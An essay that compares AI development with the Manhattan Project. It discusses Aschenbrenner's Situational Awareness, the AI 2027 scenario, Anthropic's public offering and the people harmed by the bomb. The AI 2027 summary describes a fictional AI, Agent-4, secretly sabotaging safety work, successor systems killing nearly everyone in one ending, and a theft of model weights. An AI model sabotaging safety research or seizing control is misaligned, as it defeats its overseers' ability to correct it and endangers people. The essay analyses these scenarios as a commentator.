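Torenberg's example is easier for his side than the real case was. McBombalds refuses the one use that Truman believes would end a world war. Anthropic offered its models for most purposes and refused two, at a time when the United States was not facing an invasion. It also matters that the government had built the bomb, which Torenberg calls a side issue. The Army owned the bombs because Congress had paid for them, and the scientists claimed only a right to be heard. A government that wants the same authority over AI could pass a law defining that authority, which companies would have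 to obey or challenge in court.

Szilard's petition was compatible with Torenberg's principle because it left the decision to Truman. Advising an elected leader is different from being able to veto the leader's decision, and the atomic scientists only advised. Oppenheimer went further than Torenberg would ask, since he discouraged the staff at Los Alamos from even giving advice.

Torenberg offers a choice between the company and the government. Franck's committee instead wanted the wartime allies and the American public to approve any attack beforehand. Amodei's call for checks and balances points in a similar direction, though it would be stronger if it specified who should check Anthropic.

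### The comparison with Herman Kahn

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an essay from Common Dreams, calls the heads of AI companies "the Herman Kahns of our time". Kahn was a strategist at RAND whose book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) argued that a nuclear war would be terrible but that a country could survive it. He calculated that a war with the Soviet Union might kill as many as 160 million Americans, and he thought most of the survivors and their descendants could still live normal, happy lives. In a review, the mathematician James Newman asked whether Kahn existed and called the book a moral tract on mass murder. Kahn also helped inspire the title character of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*.

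The essay attributes the same detachment to AI leaders who say their products might end the world and keep building them. Its best example is Altman's 2015 remark, made months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been half joking. The essay also addresses two supposed differences between the AI race and the nuclear one: the pursuit of profit and some enthusiasts' belief that AI should succeed the human race. It argues that many such differences are overstated because technology usually serves whoever already holds power.

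Some AI leaders resemble Kahn in one respect. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 25 percent and continue their work, which means weighing mass death against other things, as he did. Kahn's defenders would say that somebody has to do this. A government that refuses to compare a war that kills 20 million people with one that kills 160 million may blunder into the worse one, and a lab doesn't become safer by refusing to estimate its risks.

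The comparison is weak in other ways. Kahn tried to persuade Americans that they feared nuclear war too much, whereas Amodei and Altman signed a statement that helped spread fear of extinction. Kahn's argument also depended on there being survivors, which extinction rules out. And he advised others about weapons he neither owned nor sold, so the heads of AI companies have far more direct responsibility than he had.

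Ellsberg's memories make the gap between Kahn and the atomic scientists look smaller than the essay suggests. At his first RAND meeting, Ellsberg, the youngest person there, gave an opinion, and Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted that people he respected were taking him seriously. He worked 70-hour weeks that summer. He and another young economist didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president, and he compared their concentration to that of the Manhattan Project scientists.

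Those colleagues were sincere, clever and convinced that they were saving the world, but they were responding to a missile gap that did not exist. Ellsberg later judged that they had made the world less safe, "unintentionally, yet inexcusably". He could reach that judgment only after seeing the estimate of four missiles, which most people who shared his fear never saw.

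## What the comparison leads writers of AI scenarios to emphasize

The history of the atomic bomb offers writers of AI scenarios a complete plot. A few scientists foresee the weapon and write to the president, an enemy may be working on it too, the government takes over the work in secret, and one explosion changes the world. Two of the best-known AI scenarios follow much of this plot, though only one makes much use of the physicists. The scenarios' writers may have taken the plot from the 1940s or arrived at it through their beliefs about AI and their jobs in the labs.

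### How a remembered event changes a decision

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether people borrow lessons from history without noticing. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave political science students an invented crisis in which a dictatorship was threatening a small democracy that had asked the United States for help. The students had to recommend what the United States should do.

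Gilovich gave every student the same strategic facts but varied details irrelevant to the decision. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named for the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war, so the details seem to have influenced them without their knowing it.

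The students read a short story once and had no responsibility for the outcome. People who spend months on a forecast have more time to notice a false resemblance, but also more time to get attached to one.

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether the historical comparisons American leaders consciously made before escalating the Vietnam War in 1965 shaped their decisions or only helped to justify them. He interviewed senior officials and studied what they had said to each other in private, where they had no public to persuade.

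He concluded that leaders use analogies to define the situation, judge the stakes and think of a response, and then to estimate whether the response will succeed, whether it is right and what dangers it carries. Officials who thought of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, or of the Korean War favored intervening. According to notes on *Analogies at War*, Korea also made them cautious, because China had entered that war when American troops advanced toward its border. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was a warning against intervening at all.

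Khong used Korea to explain why President Lyndon Johnson sent ground troops but did not invade North Vietnam. A general wish to stop communism could have led Johnson to a harsher or milder war, but the memory of Korea favored the course he took. A useful way to judge any analogy is therefore to look for a choice that the person's other beliefs left open and see whether the analogy settled it.

Someone who compares AI to the Manhattan Project can complete all six tasks at once, which few other episodes allow. The situation is a race for a weapon, the stakes are national survival, and the response is a secret government program. That program succeeded in about three years, seemed right because the alternative was Hitler, and faced spies as its main danger.

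### The physicists in Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people, by about 2027. According to the essay's chapter summaries, hundreds of millions of copies of it could then take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

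At the start of his scenario, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen. He said they might turn out to be an odd footnote or "go down in history like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". The three physicists later disagreed over the attack on Japan and over the hydrogen bomb, which Teller campaigned for. Aschenbrenner groups them because they saw what was coming, so the comparison doesn't show readers what to do next.

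Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive yields about a thousandfold within seven years. Aschenbrenner also predicts that the American government will eventually run AGI development itself, in an effort he calls "The Project". Notes on *Situational Awareness* describe this effort as analogous to the Manhattan Project and put its likely start around 2027 or 2028.

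He makes the most detailed use of the physicists in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, which is about theft. He argues that labs have two things to protect. One is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model, which a spy could copy as a file. The other is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for building better models, which an employee could reveal in conversation. He estimated that stealing the methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Without better security, he wrote, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

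The chapter opens with a passage from Rhodes in which Szilard, Teller and others try to persuade Niels Bohr to keep fission results out of the journals, and Bohr insists that physics must never become secret. Later Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained an exact copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Near the end he tells a story about graphite, again citing Rhodes.

### How much the graphite secret mattered

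A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The two main candidates in 1940 were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Aschenbrenner calls graphite a moderator for a bomb, but it was meant for the reactors that would make plutonium. That autumn Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work, and Szilard asked him not to publish them. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper", but after further appeals Fermi reluctantly agreed.

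Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got too high a figure. He concluded that graphite could not sustain a chain reaction. Because Fermi had not published his own result, the Germans could not check Bothe's against it, and they pursued heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner writes that this wrong path "ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

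The events happened, but "doomed" overstates their importance. Bothe's graphite probably contained impurities, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected as much and told the army's weapons office. The office judged that very pure graphite would cost too much and kept to heavy water, which it could get from occupied Norway. A published American result would have strengthened Hanle's case, so Szilard's appeal for secrecy may well have helped. But Germany decided against a full-scale program in 1942 partly because of the cost of building a whole industry, which it would have faced even with a good moderator. The evidence better fits Katja Grace's more cautious verdict that Szilard's secrecy was a reasonable bet but may have had little effect.

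Aschenbrenner uses the story as proof that a single withheld result can decide a race. The example works because Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues could keep one number among a handful of people. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, though he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. The Manhattan Project after 1942 is a closer historical match for a large organization, and Soviet spies penetrated it despite guards, censors and security clearances. Aschenbrenner could reply that this is a reason for even stronger security. He wants measures beyond anything the wartime scientists accepted, including constant monitoring, rigid separation of teams and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".

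The chapter's history stops in 1941, before Szilard's views on secrecy changed. By 1945 he had signed the Franck Report, which treated any lead as temporary and called for an international agreement. Aschenbrenner might not object to the idea that a lead is temporary, since he wants one of only one or two years, to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. But a reader who meets Szilard only as the "leading apostle of secrecy" would not learn that he came to want an international agreement.

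*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Aschenbrenner's story of national danger "performative", meaning that telling it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting everyone. The atomic scientists had both aims, since the 1939 letter asked one country to get ahead and the Franck Report asked all countries to accept limits. The history of the bomb does not commit anyone to putting the nation first, so Aschenbrenner's preference for doing so must come partly from something else, such as his view of China's government.

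### Nuclear weapons without the physicists in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the company's research. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft in a livelier style.

Much of the plot is about who holds secrets. By January 2027 only about 250 people, four-fifths of them OpenBrain researchers, know the full abilities of a system named Agent-2, not counting the Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company. In February China steals Agent-2. In a note describing the theft, the thieves use an insider's credentials to reach about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each, and the whole active operation takes under two hours. The White House responds with cyberattacks and closer supervision of OpenBrain, and both countries move military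 forces around Taiwan.

By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a more capable system, Agent-4, doing research at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its predecessor, Agent-3, finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety work. The company's alignment researchers write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to The New York Times in October. The government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company, and the story has two endings that depend on how the committee votes. In one, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and the researchers expose Agent-4 and shut it off.

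AI 2027 refers to nuclear weapons, nuclear war or nuclear controls in nine passages of its main story, counting all of the race ending and the slowdown ending as far as April 2028. None of these passages mentions the Manhattan Project, Los Alamos, Hiroshima, Szilard or Oppenheimer. Instead, officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, diplomats look to past arms treaties as a starting point, and one proposal is an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. A footnote cites an argument that mutual assured destruction, the fear that each side could destroy the other, also applies to AGI. Albert Einstein's name comes up once, as a physicist whom an AI surpasses.

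Kokotajlo and colleagues take their nuclear examples from the Cold War, when both sides already had bombs. Their precedent for an AI that escapes and joins a foreign power is Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and returned with local allies to destroy it. In the web version of *AI 2027*, they compare their task to predicting a third world war, and its value to that of the American military's exercises about Taiwan.

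They knew Aschenbrenner's essay, since their chapter on January 2027 links to its chapter *Lock Down the Labs*. A scenario writer can thus adopt a concern about stolen secrets from someone who illustrated it with Szilard, without mentioning Szilard. But the link shows only that they had read the chapter or thought it worth citing. They could have got the concern elsewhere, because the theft of AI secrets was already a subject of research and prosecution.

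Their later work has been mostly about forecasting. They have revised the original forecast several times, and in July 2025 they moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders about a year and a half later. By August 2026 they had published a newer work, *AI 2040*. That month AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the team, covered how fast AI abilities and computing power grow, what misaligned AI would want and why the story has two endings. Its published outline does not list the bomb as a topic.

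### Two texts with a different plot

Two other 2025 texts about AI's future don't follow this plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebelled or seized power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to them.

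A company that keeps people in a job that AI does more cheaply will lose business, and a government that refuses to use AI may fall behind its neighbors. Each step can look sensible, and no one person has to make a terrible decision. Kulveit and colleagues believe the result could be permanent and as bad as extinction. The disaster they describe has no equivalent of the Trinity test, and it would be hard to identify which scientist should have given a warning, or to whom.

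Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the premise of a sudden transformation. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to reorganize around them. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect the later stages to stay slow even if invention speeds up. They think people can remain in control of AI and that much future work will consist of supervising it.

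They also oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means preparing many institutions to withstand and recover from harm. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tested their confidence in human control, but their claim that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly does not depend on it.

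### Six features in four texts

The table shows which of six features of the bomb's history appear in each text. "Partly" means a feature is present in a weaker or different form.

| Feature | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders as protagonists | **Yes.** A few hundred people see what is coming | **Yes.** A small group of researchers and officials knows the truth | **No.** Institutions and markets drive events | **No.** Businesses, users and regulators decide the pace |
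| A memo that wakes the government | **Partly.** The essay itself urges Washington to act | **Yes.** A leaked memo leads to the Oversight Committee | **No** | **No** |
| A rival state | **Yes.** China could steal the lead | **Yes.** China's DeepCent competes with OpenBrain in both endings | **Partly.** States compete, with no single enemy | **Partly.** Narayanan and Kapoor discuss arms races but doubt that one race decides everything |
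| Secrecy and theft | **Yes.** Weights, methods and the graphite story | **Yes.** China steals Agent-2 | **No** | **No.** They argue against relying on restriction |
| One threshold event | **Yes.** A decade of progress in a year or less | **Yes.** Automated research, then one vote | **No.** Influence drains away step by step | **No.** Adoption takes decades |
| Builders lose control of their work | **Yes.** The government takes over | **Yes.** The AI systems take over in one ending | **Partly.** Humanity as a whole loses influence | **No.** People stay in control |

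This small reading exercise covers four texts, chosen because they differ, and nobody has checked the markings independently. The markings for *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI as Normal Technology* are based on the papers' central arguments rather than a line-by-line count, so they may miss minor mentions.

Two of the markings are debatable. The memo in *AI 2027* could be marked "partly", because the president had already seen an early version of Agent-3 and the White House was nervous before the leak. The memo alerts officials to a danger inside a program they already supervise, whereas Szilard was telling Roosevelt about a possibility he had probably never considered.

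The last row combines two ways of losing control. In 1945 the builders lost control of the bomb to their own government. Aschenbrenner expects the same to happen with AI, and he largely welcomes it. In *AI 2027* the lasting loss of control is to the AI systems, which has no parallel in the 1940s. If the row counted only loss to a government, *AI 2027* would be marked "partly" because of the Oversight Committee and the mergers that the president arranges in the slowdown ending.

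With either of these changes, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* would still share most of the features, and the other two texts would have few or none in full. But the totals are weak evidence of influence. The features of *AI 2027* match the bomb's history about as well as those of *Situational Awareness*, even though Aschenbrenner often mentions the physicists and Kokotajlo and colleagues never do in the chapters counted.

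### Other reasons for the same plot

Beliefs about automated research could explain four of the six features in the table without the comparison to Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predict that AI will soon do AI research itself, so that a small lead grows quickly. Anyone who believes this has reason to expect a short, decisive period in which the people running the leading lab matter enormously and a rival's best chance of catching up is theft. If the systems improve faster than people can check them, the builders may lose control.

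*Gradual Disempowerment* supports this explanation. Kulveit and colleagues fear a catastrophe as large as the one in the race ending, but their argument does not need a sudden jump in AI ability, and their scenario does not feature insiders, spies or a single decisive moment. Fear of disaster alone therefore does not lead writers to emphasize these elements.

The writers' jobs could explain other parts of the scenarios. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo at OpenAI warning that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that he had shared it with some board members after a security incident. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. He hardly needed Szilard's example to think of a story in which an insider writes a warning about secrets and meets resistance. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and signed the 2024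 letter on the right to warn, and *AI 2027* includes a whistleblower. In the same scenario, OpenBrain dismisses people who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might talk.

Writers also drew on recent events. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner describes a Google employee whom prosecutors charged with stealing AI code. The man pasted the code into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network, and he was not caught immediately. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their security levels on a study by RAND, the research organization where Ellsberg had worked, on how to protect model weights. Competition between the United States and China was official policy in both countries. A forecaster would need a reason to leave out theft, security or this competition.

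Writers who have worked in AI labs do not always tell the same story. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had worked at Anthropic, where the bomb's history later became popular reading. Only one member of the *AI 2027* team, Kokotajlo, is identified as a former employee of a frontier lab. Another member, Thomas Larsen, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Grace's study of Szilard, so he may have known the history well without using it.

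AI researchers' expectations could also be a cause of the popularity of Rhodes's book among them, rather than a result of reading it. People who already expect a sudden, dangerous breakthrough are likely to find the book absorbing and recommend it to colleagues. Aschenbrenner may have added the graphite story to an argument he had already finished because the story was vivid and his readers admired Szilard.

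### Where the comparison may have mattered

Khong's test is to look for a choice that the writers' other beliefs left open. The government's role is the best candidate. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team agree about automated research and fear Chinese theft, and former OpenAI employees are among them, but they differ about what the US government will do.

Aschenbrenner predicts a government-led project with a name that recalls the 1940s. In *AI 2027*, an aide drafts a memo with options up to full nationalization, but the president decides against nationalizing because advisers from the technology industry tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The companies stay private under growing government supervision. Even in the slowdown ending, where the president uses wartime production powers to move most of the leading companies' computing power into OpenBrain, executives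 sit beside officials on the committee in charge. By contrast, the Army gave nobody at the Met Lab an equal vote on using the bomb.

This difference fits the idea that the Manhattan Project shaped Aschenbrenner's forecast but not *AI 2027*. But he gives a separate reason for his view. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even if private companies went all out to protect them, and that getting the chance below 10 percent would more or less require a government project. *AI 2027* also appeared ten months later, under a new president who was friendlier to the technology industry, and after its team had played out possible futures in about 25 tabletop exercises.

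Early results favor the more private version. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was likewise over a contract. Dubach argues that political coalitions are harder to predict than trends in computing, and that may fully explain the difference. But forecasters usually have trend lines for computing and must rely on precedents for politics, so a misleading precedent would do the most harm to their political forecasts. Aschenbrenner's date for The Project has not yet arrived, and a shock could still prove him right.

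The comparison may also affect readers more than writers. Gilovich's students changed their recommendations because of the name of a hall. A reader of *Situational Awareness* meets Szilard, Los Alamos and a government effort called The Project while deciding whether the state should take over AI development. A reader who already admires the Manhattan Project may be more willing to agree, whatever first convinced Aschenbrenner. Researchers could test this more easily than the rest of the objection in *Against Aschenbrenner*.

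### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Dated drafts and notes would help show how much the comparison influenced Aschenbrenner's thinking. If he worked out his security recommendations before he came across the graphite story, the story was an illustration. If his early notes began from the Manhattan Project and he later looked for evidence that AI would follow the same course, the comparison had more influence. Khong could make a similar check because officials left records of what they said in private. Blog posts and published essays are not enough, since writers choose historical examples partly to persuade.

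In the *AI 2027* team's tabletop exercises, players act as governments and companies and decide what to do next. If the team knew which players had read about the atomic bomb, it could use its records to compare how often they and the other players chose theft, secrecy or a government takeover. A difference would be suggestive at most, because people who read about the bomb may differ in other ways, such as being more worried about AI.

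Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and before Nolan's film. It dealt mainly with chatbots, propaganda and computer chips, and had little of the drama inside a lab that fills *AI 2027*. This fits the idea that the insiders and the memo in *AI 2027* came from his job at OpenAI. But the 2021 scenario ends in 2026, before he expected AI to transform research, so it may have stopped too early to include that drama.

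The strongest test would combine Gilovich's method with a change in the technical assumptions. Researchers would ask several hundred people to write a short scenario from background sheets that differed in only two ways. Half the sheets would state that AI will automate its own research within a year, and half that progress will stay gradual. Within each half, some sheets would contain irrelevant details that recall the Manhattan Project, such as a laboratory in the New Mexico desert, and others would contain details that recall the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Readers who did not know which sheet each writer had received would then check the scenarios for the six features.

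If beliefs about speed explain the plot, insiders, theft and a decisive moment should be common in scenarios where research is automated, whatever the background details. If the comparison explains it, participants given the New Mexico sheets should include more of these features even when progress is gradual. Recruiting both lab employees and outsiders would show whether working in a lab matters separately. The experiment could not show why Aschenbrenner wrote what he did in 2024. A few details on a sheet are also a weak substitute for 900 pages of Rhodes, so if the sheets had a small effect, longer exposure might still have a larger one.

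## What the comparison leaves out

AI scenarios modeled on the story of the atomic bomb include a government project, an enemy and a few insiders who see what is coming. Peggy Noonan, in an October 2026 column on Sam Altman in Mint, objects that AI has no government project, and for that reason calls the two efforts "polar opposites." Other critics say the story rarely includes people such as uranium miners and data workers, and they point out how few physicists refused to build the bomb.

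### The state as owner

Noonan cares most about who answers for the public's safety. An elected government owned the bomb, while private companies own AI, and she doubts that anyone high in the government understands what the labs are doing.

She gives the wartime government too much credit when she writes that it understood the exact nature of the science. Scientists had to bring the idea of an atomic bomb to Roosevelt, and his uranium committee then neglected the 1941 British report. The government learned by hiring people who knew the physics, and it could do the same with people who know AI.

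The government also had to work to secure ownership of the bomb. According to WVIA (2008), some people worried that scientists who held patents on the project's inventions might use them to control what happened to those inventions. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* describes how the government responded by systematically trying to gain legal ownership of the whole field. By January 1947 the project's patent division had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed about 2,100 secret applications, covering everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". The worry about patents resembles the Department of War's situation in 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow two uses of models it owned.

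The physicists did care about money. Szilard wanted payment for the chain-reaction patent he had filed before the war. Fermi argued with officials over royalties for a slow-neutron process that, according to *Slow Neutrons*, most military and industrial uses of atomic energy involved. In the 2014 interview for MIRI, Wellerstein said that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to use patents to keep some control over their work and to put any profits back into science. But a claim for royalties is much less than ownership, since neither man could sell a bomb or refuse to deliver one.

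Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he would press a button that made OpenAI and all its competitors pause until AI was safe. He replied that "things like antitrust exemptions" would have to come before any such discussion, which Noonan took as proof that he was a "lawyered-up billionaire" rather than a visionary. Altman's answer was evasive, but private ownership does create this problem, because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking the law. The Army owned the American bomb laboratories and could have ordered them all to stop.

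Many people who use the comparison know about this difference. Erik Torenberg discussed it by imagining a company that owned the bomb, and John Mark Hansen warned that companies' ownership of ideas takes decisions away from the public. The difference is easier to miss in lab leaders' accounts of themselves, as when an executive identifies with Szilard, who had no company to run.

### What Anthropic's founders hold

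In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent higher.

Anthropic's founders own shares in their company, whereas no physicist's salary in 1945 depended on the price of atomic bombs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' stakes. Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million shares, including options and stock units, and he and the other six founders each sold 3,378,378. At the offering price, the shares he sold were worth about $280 million and his remaining stake was worth roughly $19.7 billion.

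The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Amodei first made the pledge in a January essay that warned about AI's risks and argued that people who get rich from the technology should help deal with its economic effects. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* gives this history and adds that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. If Amodei keeps his promise, he will still have nearly $4 billion at the offering price, so the pledge greatly reduces his financial interest in the company's success but doesn't remove it.

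Giving away stock hardly reduces a founder's control. The founders will jointly direct a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, and each can keep a say in it after giving away as much as 98 percent of his or her stock. One defense of this arrangement is that outside shareholders can't force the founders to put profit ahead of safety. But Noonan's complaint is about private people holding public power, and giving away a fortune doesn't make a founder more accountable. Another special share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, which is a real check if the trust is willing to appoint directors who will overrule the founders.

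Anthropic has made a similar choice with its charitable fund, which will receive 5 percent of the company's shares. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic will own the fund outright instead of setting up a nonprofit foundation, which would have to pay out a minimum each year and publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said the drawback is that "decision-making stays with the company".

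### The charge that warnings serve the company

The New Republic published the most developed version of this charge in 2026, after Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of models it judged too risky. The writer, a climate reporter, compares AI executives with oil companies rather than physicists. Once governments seemed ready to act on global warming, oil companies began to repeat the scientists' warnings and published their own plans, while still lobbying against rules they disliked. Most of those plans have since shrunk.

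The same writer argues that Altman and Amodei gain from claiming special knowledge, because if only they understand how powerful their products are, it is hard to see who else could write the rules. They also have a business reason to talk about paradise or extinction rather than outcomes in between, such as a company automating some office jobs and paying more than it expected.

Critics had made a shorter version of the charge in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Baker alongside the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who wrote that the signers were bluffing, in effect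 shouting "hold me back!" In an email to the magazine, Rushkoff said he thought most of them meant well.

The stock offering can't show whether they do. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to slow down, writing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Less than ten weeks later, investors paid more for the shares than Anthropic had expected. Talk of danger may make a product sound powerful and help to sell it, or Amodei may have meant every word and investors didn't believe a slowdown would happen.

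Warnings can also hurt a company in court. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. An executive's public statements about danger may help the plaintiffs show what the company knew. Other warnings are closer to legal routine. According to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* topic page, the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus include the end of humanity. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves against later claims that they failed to warn investors.

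The strongest evidence against the charge of insincerity is that some people gave something up, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic without his shares. Hinton had already left Google when he began warning the public at length. The employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for tools to slow AI down are weaker evidence, because their employers approved. The proposal to let the government block new models would also bind Anthropic, though the climate reporter expects executives to favor whatever rules protect their business. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports a rule that it would find expensive. By that test, OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in the states count against it.

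Yann LeCun makes a different accusation. Another Fortune headline quotes him calling Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. These accusations don't settle whether the warnings are true, since a person with shares to sell can still be right, but they do affect how much someone who can't check the warnings should trust them. Franck's committee also claimed special knowledge, but it had nothing to sell and asked for the public to be consulted. AI executives who invoke the atomic scientists seldom mention these sources of the physicists' credibility.

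### The people outside the laboratories

The physicists were a tiny part of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to count the rest. His figures appear below beside those for the Chicago dissenters.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Total hires by the end of 1946 | About 610,000 |
| Total hires by August 1945 | About 485,000 |
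| Employees at the peak, June 1944 | 125,310 |
| Los Alamos and related sites | A couple of thousand at most |
| Voters in the Chicago poll, July 1945 | 150 |
| Signers of Szilard's petition at Chicago | 70 |

The estimate for August 1945 assumes that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workers every month, and some people may have joined twice. Even so, around half a million people probably helped to make the bomb, most of them at Oak Ridge and Hanford. On average, 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left each month. Of those who resigned, 26 percent cited illness and 13 percent cited poor working conditions.

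Wellerstein told a reader that construction workers faced more danger than anyone else on the project, mostly from ordinary accidents, and that some died without knowing that the site had anything to do with atomic energy. This helps explain why the dissenters were scientists, since workers who didn't know what the site was for couldn't object to its purpose.

Uranium miners and people who lived downwind of the tests had even less say. Congress passed a law to compensate many of them in 1990. Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, reports that a spending bill extended and expanded the program in July 2025. People harmed by the Trinity test became eligible for the first time, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice accepts claims only from uranium workers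 who worked in one of eleven states, generally for at least a year, and developed a listed disease.

Nobody knows how many people the Trinity test harmed. Tina Cordova, a cancer survivor who helped found a group for people downwind of the test, said that the government "has never, ever assessed the damage". She told the Albuquerque Journal that tens of thousands of New Mexicans might qualify for compensation (*As Trinity test anniversary looms, downwinders grateful for big political win*).

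The atomic scientists overlooked these people too. Franck's committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and one option in the Chicago poll was a demonstration in the United States. Either demonstration would at first have spared a Japanese city. But the Trinity test also took place in a desert, and people lived downwind of it. Franck and his colleagues wrote before anyone had seen an atomic explosion, so they had less reason to think of fallout than anyone who repeats their proposal now. Much of the harm from mining and testing came later, under the civilian commission that the scientists' movement had campaigned for.

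Nearly every account describes the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the bomb's victims, but accounts much less often describe them as people who warned about it. Nihon Hidankyo, an organization of survivors, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for its efforts to end nuclear war, the same year Hinton shared the physics prize. Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how deep learning works, wrote about the two prizes in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* and asked whether a future committee would give a peace prize to people cleaning up after today's AI scientists.

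Cooper is one of several writers who make the comparison and also mention the victims. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, by a legislator promoting bills on AI, names the residents of New Mexico, the Marshallese and the Navajo Nation among those harmed by mining and testing. Lab employees have said less about the victims. The three who used atomic images when signing the July 2026 statement wrote about chain reactions, splitting the atom and igniting the atmosphere.

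### The people AI already affects

The nearest counterparts in AI to the Oak Ridge operators are data workers, who label images, rate a model's answers and identify violent or abusive text so that a system can learn from their work. The product depends on them, but stories about it rarely mention them. The legislator's essay has one sentence on "exploitative labor practices" at home and abroad. Baker listed "exploited labor" among the present harms of AI, along with stolen data, algorithms that amplify harm and heavy use of resources. Neither writer says how many data workers there are or what they earn.

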